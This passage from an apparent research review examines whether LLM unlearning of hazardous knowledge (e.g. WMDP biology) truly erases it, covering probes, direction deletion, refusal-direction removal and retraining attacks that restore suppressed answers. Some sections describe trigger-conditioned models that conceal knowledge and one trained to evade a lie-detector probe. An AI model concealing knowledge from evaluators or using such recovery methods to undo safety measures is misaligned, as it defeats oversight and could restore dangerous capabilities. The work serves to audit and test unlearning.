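| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 78% |

Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once all helped somewhat, but none removed all the information about the attribute. Training only penalizes the network for information the current adversary detects, so a new classifier can use whatever that adversary missed. Elazar and Goldberg advise against relying on adversarial training to hide an attribute.

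The same risk applies to PARS, so a convincing test needs new probes, including some at layers not used in training. For the stag-party question, a probe on the PARS model produced nonsense about Silicon Valley, but that probe was at layer 28, one of the four layers used to train PARS.

### Traces of memorised passages

Rupa and Andy's probe detects whether a model has memorised a passage, without recovering its contents. At the deepest layer of Pythia-70M, its accuracy was 92.9% before unlearning, 92.9% after NPO and 85.7% after RMU. The RMU result is poor evidence of hidden memory because RMU barely affected recitation, lowering the log-probability of the memorised passages by only 0.02.

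A small transformer that had memorised nine secrets gave a clearer result. It could be compared with a true reference, a second network trained without ever storing the secrets. The first network was then trained to imitate the reference network's outputs, which reduced its probability of reciting a secret from 0.98 to 0.00003. Yet at one layer the probe still identified memorised passages with 92.2% accuracy, while its accuracy on the reference network never exceeded 66.1%. Although the two networks gave nearly the same outputs, only the first had traces of the secrets in its hidden states.

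Rupa and Andy's own method, probe-geometry alignment, resembles PARS. It regularly refits a linear probe at each chosen layer and trains the model to place memorised passages and their controls at the same position along the probe's direction, leaving everything at right angles to it free to vary. On Pythia-70M this lowered the log-probability of the memorised passages by 3.25, a drop in probability by a factor of about 26, while perplexity on other text rose from 191 to 216. NPO suppressed recitation more but raised perplexity to 491.

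The first version of the paper, from May 2026, presented probe accuracies far below chance as erasure. But an attacker can reverse such a probe's answers, so the revised version instead reports the larger of a and 1 − a, where a is the probe's accuracy. This measure inflates scores when there are so few passages. With only seven, a useless probe averages 65.6%.

Rupa and Andy also gave an attacker eight types of classifier. The best reached 89.6% using the last token's hidden state, as the training had, compared with 95.5% on the original model. When the attacker averaged the hidden states of all the tokens instead, the best reached 97.9%. Rupa and Andy then trained on the averaged states as well. A linear probe at the third layer fell to 54.8%, but the best nonlinear probe still reached 78.9%.

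On Mistral-7B, the results depended on the layer. The corrected accuracy fell from at least 98.8% to between 50.0% and 71.4% at the five layers used for training, but was still 88.1% at another layer.

### Traces in the weights

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked for leftover knowledge in the weights instead of the hidden states. Part of each transformer layer adds up thousands of fixed vectors, in amounts that depend on the text:

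m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

The v's are weights, and the output layer can convert each one into token scores. One of them gives its highest scores to fragments such as "Harry", "Pot", "Hog" and "Herm", so it evidently promotes words about Harry Potter. Hong and colleagues call this a concept vector. They searched two 7-billion-parameter models and kept a vector only if adding noise to it changed the model's answers about that vector's concept much more than answers about other concepts. This left 285 vectors.

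Hong and colleagues then unlearned each concept and measured how much its vector had changed. The table gives results for LLaMA 2. The last two columns compare the model's answers before and after unlearning, with 1 meaning identical. MEMIT edits weights directly, and in the last row they damaged the concept vector itself.

| Method | Overlap in top tokens | Cosine with old vector | Answers about the concept | Other answers |
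|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.157 | 0.204 |
| MEMIT | 0.813 | 0.964 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Damaging the vector | 0.058 | 0.194 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

NPO and RMU changed the answers substantially but barely changed the concept vectors. This isn't surprising for RMU, because the LLaMA vectors lie in layers 12 to 27, well beyond the early layers that RMU trained in Zephyr.

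Damaging one of about 350,000 vectors substantially changed the answers about its concept and left other answers almost intact. The remaining similarity of 0.532 suggests that other weights also store knowledge of the concept. Hong and colleagues therefore consider changing the vector necessary but not sufficient for erasure.

The stored vectors were still usable after unlearning, because attack prompts could activate them. One unlearning method lowered the average amount m for a concept's vector from 2.50 to 1.42, but an automated attack then raised it to 2.92. Unlearned models aren't especially vulnerable to this attack, which raised m by about as much in the original model, to 4.02. The benchmark covers concepts that are easy to find in the weights, such as famous characters, and knowledge spread over many weights might behave differently.

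### Readings that fall to the level of unknown facts

The most favourable evidence for unlearning comes from a method borrowed from criminal investigation. In a Concealed Information Test, an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among false ones and measures the response to each. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, does the same with the options of a multiple-choice question. The method takes the hidden state at the last token of each option and computes a direction from questions that the model knows:

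w = average of (state for the correct option − mean state for the wrong options)

For a new question, the method picks the option whose hidden state has the largest inner product with w as the one the model recognises. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. In Dingeto's main comparison, the method was right 28% to 40% of the time on questions whose answers the models didn't know, so this range is a better baseline than 25%.

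The method worked well on models that hid their knowledge. One model had learned to answer wrongly unless the prompt contained a trigger, and the method still found 85% of the answers it concealed. On two such models built by other researchers, it found 93% and 90%. After unlearning, the results were very different:

| Model | Before | After RMU | After NPO | Unknown questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
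| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 39% | – | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85% | 36% | 38% | 35% |
| Zephyr 7B | 91% | 46% | 51% | – |

For Gemma and Qwen, recognition fell to about the level of questions that the models had never been able to answer. A positive control scored 75%, so the method was still working. Unlearning also removed some knowledge outside the target. When Dingeto unlearned only cybersecurity in Gemma, recognition fell to 34% in cybersecurity, but also from 91% to 68% in biology and from 76% to 51% in chemistry.

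Zephyr kept more of its recognition, about 32% after RMU and 39% after NPO, measured from a baseline of 25%. Reisizadeh and colleagues also used Zephyr for their WMDP test, where RMU leaked more than NPO. Nothing in the recognition results suggests that RMU was worse, though the difference between the methods is small and the confidence intervals overlap.

RMU also performed best in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026), which compared five methods on TOFU. After every method, linear probes could still predict whether a text belonged to the forget set. To measure how much of this information had survived, Goel and colleagues trained one probe on the original model and one on the unlearned model, and required the two to agree. For Llama, 0.41 bits survived gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the forget set, while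 0.26 bits survived NPO and 0.08 survived RMU. A model retrained without the forget set had 0.002 bits, so RMU left about 40 times as much information as retraining did.

These estimates are rough. Under the paper's definitions, the information that unlearning removed and the information that survived should add up to what the original model contained, so the total should be the same for every unlearning method. But for Llama, the reported totals range from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. RMU's lead over gradient ascent is larger than this discrepancy, while its lead over NPO is smaller.

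### Why the readings disagree

The type of probe could explain much of the conflict. Dingeto's method looks for one direction that marks correct options across all questions. If RMU destroyed that direction but left the facts in some other form, recognition would fall to the baseline, but a probe that generates text might still recover the facts. Conversely, a large generative probe might produce passable biology answers from a model that had lost the facts.

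One of Dingeto's own experiments shows that a model can retain knowledge even when the method gives a baseline reading. Dingeto trained a model to defeat the method while still answering 71% of questions correctly when given a trigger. Without the trigger, recognition fell to 34%, and a stronger linear probe and a neural network did no better. But the model answered only 11% of questions correctly without the trigger, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must still have been computing the right answers in order to avoid them. Dingeto didn't report trying the stronger probes on the models unlearned with RMU or NPO.

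Rupa and Andy come closest to testing this explanation directly, because they tried many probes on the same aligned model and got very different results. But their passages were mostly software licences, and their probes detected memorisation rather than answering questions.

A second possible explanation is the probes' training data. A shortage of examples can't explain Dingeto's low readings unless unlearned models need more examples than intact ones. On an intact model, ten known questions were enough for 82% accuracy, and a direction fitted to WMDP questions worked almost as well on MMLU. The generative probe had far more training data, drawn from the same benchmark as its test questions, and nobody has measured how much it learned from that data.

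How the model acquired its knowledge may matter too. When Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia-70M to memorise a new string, a probe trained on passages from its original training classified that string no better than chance. Results on TOFU, where researchers teach the facts by fine-tuning, may therefore not carry over to hazardous knowledge that a model learned in its original training. But this can't explain why Dingeto disagrees with Reisizadeh and colleagues about WMDP.

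The third explanation is that the researchers mean different things by erasure. Dingeto counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, even if further training could. Reisizadeh and colleagues require that no trained decoder can recover it from the hidden states, and Hong and colleagues look for changes in the weights. The same model could pass the first standard and fail the other two even if all the measurements were correct.

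*Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser standard. Its method projects out a direction for the subject to be forgotten, using the same formula as debiasing, and then trains the model's weights to reproduce the resulting refusals. The paper calls the result "true erasure" if the model names the subject in at most 5% of its answers and a score based on the name's probability early in the answer is below 1. Llama models with 8 and 3 billion parameters both named the subject in 0% of answers, but the larger scored 0.066 and counted as erased, while the smaller scored 3.06 and counted as only hiding its knowledge. Both measures come from the model's outputs, so a model could meet this standard and still fail every probe test described above.

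Although different definitions can explain why one team reports success and another failure, they don't explain why RMU leaks more than NPO in one study of Zephyr but not in another. Settling that would require running both the generative probe and Dingeto's method on the same unlearned copies of Zephyr, and on a model that never learned the material.

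## Evidence from editing activations

Researchers can also edit the hidden states of an unlearned model and see whether the answers come back. Suppose deleting the same direction for every question raises a model's WMDP biology score from 28% to 54%. One fixed direction can't contain the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions, so most of those answers must still have been in the model, and unlearning had only suppressed them. If the score doesn't rise, the knowledge may be gone, or the researchers may have tried the wrong edit.

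*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) proposes tests of this kind as a practical substitute for comparing the model with one retrained without the forget set.

### Deleting what unlearning added

The unlearning method RMU pushes the hidden states for hazardous text along a random direction u. Projecting out u in this test removes the push that unlearning added, whereas projection in debiasing removes the direction that carries the unwanted property.

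Suppose unlearning has added 10u = (6, 8) to both vectors from the earlier RMU example, where u = (0.6, 0.8).

| Original | After adding 10u | After projecting out u |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (8, 9) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| (3, −1) | (9, 7) | (2.4, −1.8) |

The last column is exactly what projecting the original vectors would have given. They lose only their own components along u, and in a space of 4,096 dimensions a random direction accounts for very little of a typical hidden state.

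However, RMU trains the model to give all hazardous tokens the same hidden state, not to add the same vector to each token's hidden state. If training fully succeeded, both vectors would become (6, 8), and projection would turn both into (0, 0). How much information projection recovers therefore depends on how far training fell short of its target.

### A shallow effect and a deeper one

In 2024, two researchers studied the version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had unlearned with RMU. On hazardous prompts, the model wrote gibberish, and its hidden states suddenly grew longer at the layer where RMU applies its loss. When the researchers deleted one direction for biology and one for cybersecurity from its hidden states, the model wrote fluent text again, and its hidden states became more like the original model's in both length and direction.

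About 71% of the lost accuracy came back in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. Based on the scores Li and colleagues reported for Zephyr, accuracy would recover to about 54% in biology and about 35% in cybersecurity. Zephyr's biology accuracy was 63.7% before unlearning and 31.2% after it.

Editing the activations restored the RMU model's fluency more fully than its knowledge. When the researchers asked about one biological fact, the original model gave the fact, and the RMU model produced "The" followed by blank lines. The edited model produced a well-formed sentence denying that the fact existed.

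They concluded that RMU has two effects. The shallow one fills the hidden states with "junk", which projection clears. The deeper one keeps some knowledge inaccessible even after projection. They suggest that RMU changed what certain neurons write into the hidden state but not what activates them. A neuron that used to contribute something useful on hazardous text may now contribute junk, so removing the junk doesn't restore the useful contribution. Their preliminary checks of this explanation were inconclusive. An imperfect estimate of the direction may also explain some of the missing accuracy.

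One of RMU's developers replied in the comments that the WMDP paper had mostly considered a different threat, in which a company lets customers fine-tune a model over the internet and then applies unlearning, so an attacker never gets access to the hidden states. The developer still welcomed the result, and wondered whether RMU should count as unlearning or as robust refusal. A later comment pointed out that the WMDP paper acknowledges that RMU is vulnerable to attackers who have the weights.

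### Six unlearned versions of Llama 3

In 2026 another researcher extended the test to six versions of Llama 3 8B, each trained with a different method to unlearn hazardous biology. Two used RMU and NPO. A third used GradDiff, which trains the model to do worse on the forget set and well on the retain set, and a fourth used IDK-AP, which trains it to answer "I don't know". The last two combined RMU and NPO, respectively, with ILU, which is meant to make unlearning withstand later training. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP biology.

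| Method | After unlearning | After deleting a direction | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26.6% | 56.4% | 64% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.3% | 57.9% | 61% |
| RMU | 28.0% | 53.9% | 57% |
| IDK-AP | 34.9% | 42.1% | 19% |
| GradDiff | – | no confirmed recovery | – |
| NPO-ILU | – | no confirmed recovery | – |

Random directions and a matched control direction recovered no significant amount of knowledge, and MMLU accuracy stayed about the same. So the gains came from the chosen directions and weren't a general improvement.

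The researcher tried 16 settings for each of the four methods other than RMU and ILU-RMU, and reported the best. On a test of this size, the best of 16 ineffective edits might gain two or three points by chance. Chance alone isn't enough to explain the 7.2-point gain for IDK-AP, but the true gain may be somewhat lower.

The low recovery for IDK-AP doesn't show that it removed more knowledge than RMU. Peleg and colleagues distinguish RMU, which distorts the hidden states, from methods that act mainly on outputs. RMU pushes the hidden states for all hazardous text in the same direction, so its effect is easy to undo by deleting that direction. A method whose changes varied from question to question could suppress just as much knowledge without leaving one shared direction to delete.

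### Refusal does not explain the low scores

Perhaps the unlearned models still contained the answers but refused to give them. In many chat models, one direction largely controls refusal, so the researcher deleted that direction too.

This was a fair test only for ILU-RMU, where the deletion cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%. The WMDP score didn't improve, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. For RMU, the deletion only partly reduced refusals. GradDiff, NPO and NPO-ILU had left their models too incoherent to judge.

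The original Llama refused 98% of the harmful requests, but the IDK-AP version refused none, so it had no refusals to delete. A developer who checked only WMDP and MMLU would not have noticed that unlearning had removed this safeguard.

The null result for ILU-RMU is less surprising given how ordinary models handle the WMDP benchmark. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on WMDP questions with and without the answer options. The models almost never refused when given the options, even on questions they usually refused without them. Deleting the refusal direction left the probabilities of the answer letters essentially unchanged.

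They also measured the cosine between Llama's hidden states and the refusal direction. For questions the model usually refused, the cosine was 0.11 to 0.12 without the answer options and about 0.035 with them, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. Refusal therefore does little to lower multiple-choice scores. The null result rules out refusal as the reason for the ILU-RMU model's low score, but it doesn't show whether refusal hides knowledge when the model answers in its own words.

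### Training on mathematics

The same researcher trained all six models further on school mathematics problems, which contain no virology and so couldn't have taught the models the answers. The last column compares each gain with the original 73.2%.

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% → 69.5% | 62.5% → 59.2% | 92% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0% → 57.8% | 65.3% → 59.4% | 61% |
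| NPO | 26.8% → 49.3% | 54.6% → 52.8% | 48% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% → 40.4% | 47.3% → 41.1% | 14% |
| GradDiff | 26.4% → 54.1% | 24.9% → 54.7% | 59% |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2% → 44.3% | 54.7% → 57.1% | 37% |

For RMU, training restored 92% of the lost accuracy, while projection restored only 57%. Much of what projection failed to restore must therefore still have been in the model. We should read the deeper effect from 2024 differently as a result, because knowledge that remains inaccessible after the junk is removed may be hidden in some other way.

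The GradDiff result is weak evidence of recovered biology knowledge, because MMLU accuracy also rose by about 30 points. Training had probably repaired a badly damaged model. The researcher also discounted the gain for NPO-ILU, since that model still wrote incoherent text. IDK-AP regained the least from this training, but its MMLU score beforehand was 18 points below that of ILU-RMU, so the small gain may be partly due to broader damage to the model.

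### Correct letters without correct reasoning

To check whether the higher scores meant that knowledge had been restored, the researcher had the edited models write out their answers. The table separates questions that a model got right all along from those it got right only after a direction was deleted.

| Answers | Reasoning supports the answer | Correct letter, no support | Contradictory or incoherent |
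|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, newly correct | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| RMU, correct throughout | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| ILU-RMU, newly correct | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| ILU-RMU, correct throughout | 60% | 10% | 30% |

If we count only 40% of RMU's 25.9-point gain, the gap recovered falls from 57% to 23%. That correction is probably too harsh, because even when the RMU model had been right throughout, its reasoning supported the answer only 63% of the time. Much of the confusion therefore comes from the unlearned model and not from the edit. In the original Llama, only about 7% of answers were contradictory. The percentages are also consistent with groups of only about 30 answers, so the difference between 40% and 63% could be due to chance.

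NPO is the clearest example of the problem. Its multiple-choice score rose to 56.4%, the largest gain from deleting a direction, yet the model wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt, so choosing correct answers doesn't require being able to write a coherent sentence.

A model can't score that far above 25% without some information about which options are right. Part of that information may come from the options themselves, since Epifantsev and colleagues cite earlier work in which models answered multiple-choice questions without seeing the question. Someone who asked this model for an explanation would still get nothing useful, so the higher score isn't evidence that it can explain biology.

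### When the original model supplies the answers

A score can also overstate how much knowledge was recovered if the test itself supplies that knowledge. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* reports that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model. This objection could apply to both studies of deleted directions, because they used the original model to find those directions.

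Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, ran the original Zephyr and a version unlearned with RMU on the same WMDP biology questions. For each question, they replaced all of the unlearned model's hidden states at one layer with the original's. The unlearned model's accuracy rose from 30.6% to 65.8%, about the same as the original's 65.0%.

A control showed that the apparent complete recovery came from answers supplied by the original model. Sharma and Trivedi gave the original model the same questions with the options in a different order. The combined model then chose the letter that was right in the original model's order 63.8% of the time, and the letter that was right in its own order only 11.8% of the time. When they replaced only the last token's hidden state, accuracy stayed at 30.3%.

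They then repeated the test on 891 held-out questions, using a fixed direction computed from the unlearned model alone. ELM is another unlearning method that changes only a few layers.

| Model | After unlearning | After deleting the direction | With a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, RMU | 31.0% | 48.9% | 31.2% |
| Zephyr, ELM | 24.1% | 39.4% | 22.7% |

These gains close about 53% of the gap to the original model's 65.0% for RMU and 37% for ELM. MMLU accuracy rose by 1 point for RMU and 2 for ELM. Because the edits did not use the original model, some of the knowledge must have survived unlearning.

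An edit that used the original model raised the RMU version to 55.2%, which closed 71% of the gap and matched the 2024 result. The extra recovery may come from information in the original model, or that model may only have helped to locate the right direction. In both cases, most of the recovery doesn't depend on the original model.

Sharma and Trivedi also trained linear probes on the same models, and the results bear on the conflict between earlier probing studies. A probe that predicted the correct letter scored 33% on the RMU version and 67% on the original. A probe that judged each option separately scored 48% and 63%. With chance at 25%, the RMU version kept 19% of the original's above-chance accuracy on the first probe and 61% on the second. Li and colleagues had used a four-option probe when they found almost nothing left in their RMU models, so the question format may have hidden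 much of the remaining knowledge.

### A direction computed without the forgotten facts

Xiang and colleagues ruled out another way for answers to leak in. They trained models to unlearn two of TOFU's invented authors at a time by preferring "I don't know" to the true answer. They computed a direction from the effects of unlearning other authors, so the direction could not contain the facts they wanted to recover.

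Changing the hidden states along this direction restored about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and 90% in Gemma 2 9B. A direction computed only from English questions also restored answers in other languages, particularly Chinese. Random directions gave much smaller and less consistent gains. Unlearning had evidently suppressed different sets of facts in much the same way.

These figures are close to a worst case, because Xiang and colleagues used the forgotten questions to choose the strength of the edit. The setting also favoured recovery, because each forget set had only 40 questions and the models had learned the facts by fine-tuning shortly before. IDK-AP likewise trains a model to say "I don't know", but in the Llama 3 study only 19% of the accuracy lost on hazardous biology came back.

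### Writing French and understanding it

In all of these tests, researchers edited a model that had already been through unlearning. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* instead starts from an ordinary model, Gemma 3, and suppresses a single sparse-autoencoder feature specific to French. The model stopped producing French but still understood it, and its MMLU performance remained intact. The paper concludes that edits of this kind work by "biasing what the model says, not changing what the model knows".

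*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) had earlier reached a different conclusion. It reports that deleting French features made models much worse at predicting French text while hardly affecting other languages, and describes this as the loss of a specific language capability. But predicting the next French word tests production. A model that no longer tends to continue in French will do badly on it even if it can still translate the passage into English.

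*LangFIR* (2026) used the same projection formula as debiasing and found similar effects, except that deleting English features changed almost nothing at most layers. This may be because information about English is spread over many features. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out that editing features cannot change the part of a hidden state that the sparse autoencoder fails to reproduce. Knowledge can also survive in that part.

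The French result resembles Gonen and Goldberg's finding that the gender direction in word embeddings measured a word's gender association without determining it. One direction can control whether a model writes French while the knowledge of French lies elsewhere. If hazardous biology works the same way, a developer could delete a direction and see the model stop writing about the subject even though it still understands it. Tests would need to cover comprehension, for instance with multiple-choice questions or summaries, as well as free writing.

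The comparison is limited because a language is partly a form of output. A model may have separate machinery for selecting its output language, and facts about viruses may have no equivalent. In the closest test on biology, Farrell and colleagues found that setting biology features to zero did not remove a model's biology knowledge.

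## Evidence from further training

Probes and edits to hidden states reveal knowledge only where researchers apply them. Further training can change every weight in a model, so it can restore knowledge stored anywhere in the model. If a fact returns after training that didn't teach it, unlearning never removed it. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* therefore treats retraining as an upper limit on what other tests can recover.

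Training on school mathematics restored 92% of the accuracy that RMU had removed from Llama 3. But a poor recovery would have been weak evidence that the knowledge was gone, because there is little reason to expect training on mathematics to make a model start answering biology questions. A harder test is to train the model on part of the knowledge that unlearning was supposed to remove.

### Training on some forgotten facts and testing on others

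Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a definition. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has removed that date, the weights should be no different from what they would have been if the true date were 1949. In symbols,

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

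Nobody can calculate this for a language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They choose facts that people can't work out from one another and make the model unlearn all of them. Knowing the year Pac-Man came out, for example, doesn't help anyone work out when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain. They then retrain the model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the other fifth. If retraining on some facts brings back the others, it must have undone something that was suppressing both.

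They used four sets of facts:

- the years of major events in the 20th century
- MMLU questions, with different subjects for retraining and testing
- WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions, cut from 3,260 to 785 to remove overlaps
- random birth years for made-up people, which they first had to teach the model

Deeb and Roger used ordinary sentences to make Llama 3 8B unlearn each set, but retrained and tested it with multiple-choice questions. They tried RMU, GradDiff and training on wrong answers, and kept each method mild enough that accuracy on the knowledge they wanted to preserve fell by no more than 5%.

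Their measure of success is

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For the three sets that the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method. Even when RMU was applied so strongly that accuracy on the knowledge to be kept fell to 25%, retraining still recovered most of the forgotten historical dates. Łucki and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about RMU in an adversarial evaluation the same year.

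The recovery rate is higher than the gap recovered because it counts correct guesses. Suppose the original model scores 60% after retraining. A recovery rate of 88% then means a score of 52.8%, which is 79% of the original's accuracy above chance. A model that only guessed would have a recovery rate of 42%.

### Unseen words and unseen facts

The design resembles the last of the 2019 word-embedding tests, in which a classifier learned from 1,000 words and then predicted the original gender bias of 4,000 others. Its accuracy was 98.25% before hard debiasing and 88.88% after. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the equivalent of a recovery rate, which is 90%. Deeb and Roger's 88% is a recovery rate, so its closeness to the 88.88% accuracy is a coincidence.

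The word classifier could generalise because all the words shared one property. The facts about Pac-Man and Juan Carlos share almost nothing except that the model has unlearned both, so the reversal of the unlearning is what carries over from the training facts to the test facts. A high score therefore means that the unlearning method must have suppressed many unrelated facts in much the same way, as Xiang and colleagues also found with TOFU's invented authors.

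A method that hid each fact in its own way might therefore pass this test without removing anything. To try to build such a case, Deeb and Roger taught a model random birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half. The knowledge must still have been in the first half. They also trained the model to keep other birth years from the same set, so it couldn't just suppress all birthdays. Accuracy was 35% on the forgotten years and 82% on the ones it was trained to keep. Retraining on some of the forgotten years raised accuracy on the other forgotten years to 83%. The test can detect fairly selective hiding, though Deeb and Roger acknowledge that it could still miss facts hidden in separate parts of a model.

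Ordinary unlearning of the birth years was the one clear exception to Deeb and Roger's main result. RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the rates for GradDiff and training on wrong answers were below 35%. Accuracy was therefore also below 35%, close to the 31.2% reached after the same retraining by a model that had not previously seen any of the birth years. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If so, tests on other fine-tuned facts, such as TOFU's, may make unlearning look more durable than it would be for hazardous knowledge.

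This result depended on removing duplicate names from the data. In an earlier version, some names appeared twice with different birth years, and retraining did recover the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger removed them, and most of the recovery disappeared.

### Erased concepts in small networks

Researchers can see what happens to a small network's weights when knowledge returns. Kodama and colleagues continued training the two-layer networks that had unlearned one combination of inputs. They counted the combination as recovered if the network recognised it at least 80% of the time within 60 passes through the data. The table shows how often this happened. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network to recognise the combination better, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights. Distillation trains a new network to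 imitate the old one on everything except that combination.

| Unlearning method | Trained on the erased combination | Trained on all combinations | Trained only on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 100% | 100% | 46% |
| Task vector | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Distillation | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The last column matters most because the training data there contained no examples of the erased combination. The combination often came back after gradient ascent or the task vector, which had barely changed the direction of the relevant weights. It never came back in the distilled networks, whose weights for it were at right angles to the old ones. The distilled networks failed to relearn it even from data that included it along with everything else, perhaps because their weights were already arranged around the other combinations and had no room for another.

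The score counts only how often a network outputs "yes" when the combination is present, so a network that had become more likely to output "yes" for any input would also score well. But the same training didn't have this effect on the distilled networks, so it probably doesn't explain the other networks' scores.

Kodama and colleagues considered two ways unrelated training might restore a concept. Any small disturbance might be enough to undo a shallow edit, or training might push the weights back along the path that erasure had taken. They compared the weight change during this training with the change during task-vector erasure. On average, 96% to 100% of the later change lay along the same line as the earlier one, whereas a random change would average about 42% for a combination of four inputs. They conclude that training reverses the erasure.

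The measure doesn't distinguish movement back along the line from movement further away, but the concept returned, which suggests that the weights moved back. This evidence is weaker because the inputs in a combination are interchangeable, so erasure and later training may both have moved all their weights by similar amounts. That would put the two changes on the same line whatever the cause. Kodama and colleagues leave open whether large models behave the same way.

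### When the test supplies the answers

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* argues that a test can teach a model new information and then count it as recovered. The paper's example is Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU and so couldn't have known anything about TOFU's invented authors. Training it on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions from TOFU significantly raised its accuracy on other TOFU questions. If the model had first gone through unlearning, a tester might have mistaken this gain for recovered knowledge.

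The paper attributes the gain to accidental patterns in the benchmark. Shared authors might also have contributed. The set has ten questions for each of 200 authors, so 500 randomly chosen questions would include at least one about nearly every author.

Retraining may also raise accuracy by teaching a model patterns in the answer options. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) found that the right answer was the longest option in 52% of the WMDP cybersecurity questions on which retraining had raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the other questions. There were only 28 questions in all, but a model could evidently improve a little by learning to pick long answers.

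The objection extends to prompts. An optimised prompt of 100 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of about 32,000, can carry about 1,500 bits. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* estimates that specifying the answers to 55% of the WMDP biology questions takes about 1,430 bits, so in principle such a prompt could contain all those answers. But the prompts in question came from fewer than ten sample questions, which could hardly have supplied hundreds of other answers.

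Another experiment in the paper used a copy of a small Llama model, overtrained on the WMDP biology questions, to find a prompt that raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. Some of that gain may come from new information in the prompt, and some from the model making better use of knowledge it already had.

Several designs escape the objection or come close:

- Deeb and Roger's random birth years include a control model that never knew them, and its 31.2% shows how little the retraining taught.
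- Their MMLU test retrains on one group of subjects and tests on another, and in their test on historical dates the options are all years, so length gives nothing away.
- The small networks recovered a combination from data that didn't contain it, and the distilled networks served as a control.
- Mathematics problems don't teach virology.

Deeb and Roger's WMDP result is more open to the objection that retraining taught the model the answers instead of recovering them. They removed overlapping questions, but they couldn't run the control because no copy of the model had been through the same original training without the hazardous material. The recovery rate doesn't correct for this, since teaching the answers would raise both accuracies in the ratio.

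Deeb and Roger's design also doesn't avoid a second problem, which is that results can depend on the format of the questions. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* reports that retraining restored unlearned models to about their original WMDP biology accuracy when the test compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. Recovery was much weaker, particularly after NPO, when the test compared the probabilities of the answers' full text. The paper recommends reporting how much information a test could have added to the model and repeating the test in several formats. Deeb and Roger used multiple-choice questions, so their result shows that a model can again pick out the right answer, but not that it can produce it unaided.

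### Keeping general knowledge out of the update

Training a model against its own probes, as PARS does, gave no advantage over NPO after further training on TOFU. Two newer methods are based on an explanation of why unlearning is so easy to reverse. Sondej and Yang noticed that making a small Llama model forget that Paris is the capital of France also made it forget that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly. Most of what the model computes for the sentence about Paris is general, such as what a capital is, and unlearning damages that too. Retraining on any similar text can then repair the general part, and the specific facts come back with it.

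A little algebra shows where the damage comes from. When a model trains on one token, the change to a table of weights is

ΔW = g aᵀ

Here a is the vector that enters the table, and g is the gradient, which gives the desired change in the table's output. For another input b, the output changes by ΔW b = (a·b) g, in proportion to a·b.

Let a = (3, 1, 0) for Paris and b = (3, 0, 1) for Madrid, where the first entry stands for everything the two sentences share. The update's effect on Paris is a·a = 10 and its effect on Madrid is a·b = 9, or 90% as much. If we project the first axis out of a before computing the update, a becomes (0, 1, 0), and the effect is 1 on Paris and 0 on Madrid. The step must then be ten times as large to have the same effect on Paris, but it still has no effect on Madrid.

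CIR, short for collapse of irrelevant representations, applies this idea to the layers' MLP modules, which are thought to hold much of a model's factual knowledge. Sondej and Yang assume that whatever is common across many texts is irrelevant to a particular fact. They therefore project out the average vector and the leading principal components, 24 for the inputs and 36 for the gradients, and compute the update from what is left. Bolukbasi and colleagues used the same formula in debiasing to delete the unwanted property from the vectors themselves. CIR instead uses it to remove general directions from the update, leaving the vectors unchanged, so that the update targets the unwanted facts.

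In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, Sondej and Yang followed Deeb and Roger's design, retraining on 80% of the facts and testing on the rest. After retraining, CIR still reduced accuracy 80 times as much as the best competing method in biology and 30 times as much in cybersecurity. They stopped CIR once the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, but allowed the competing methods a rise of up to 3%.

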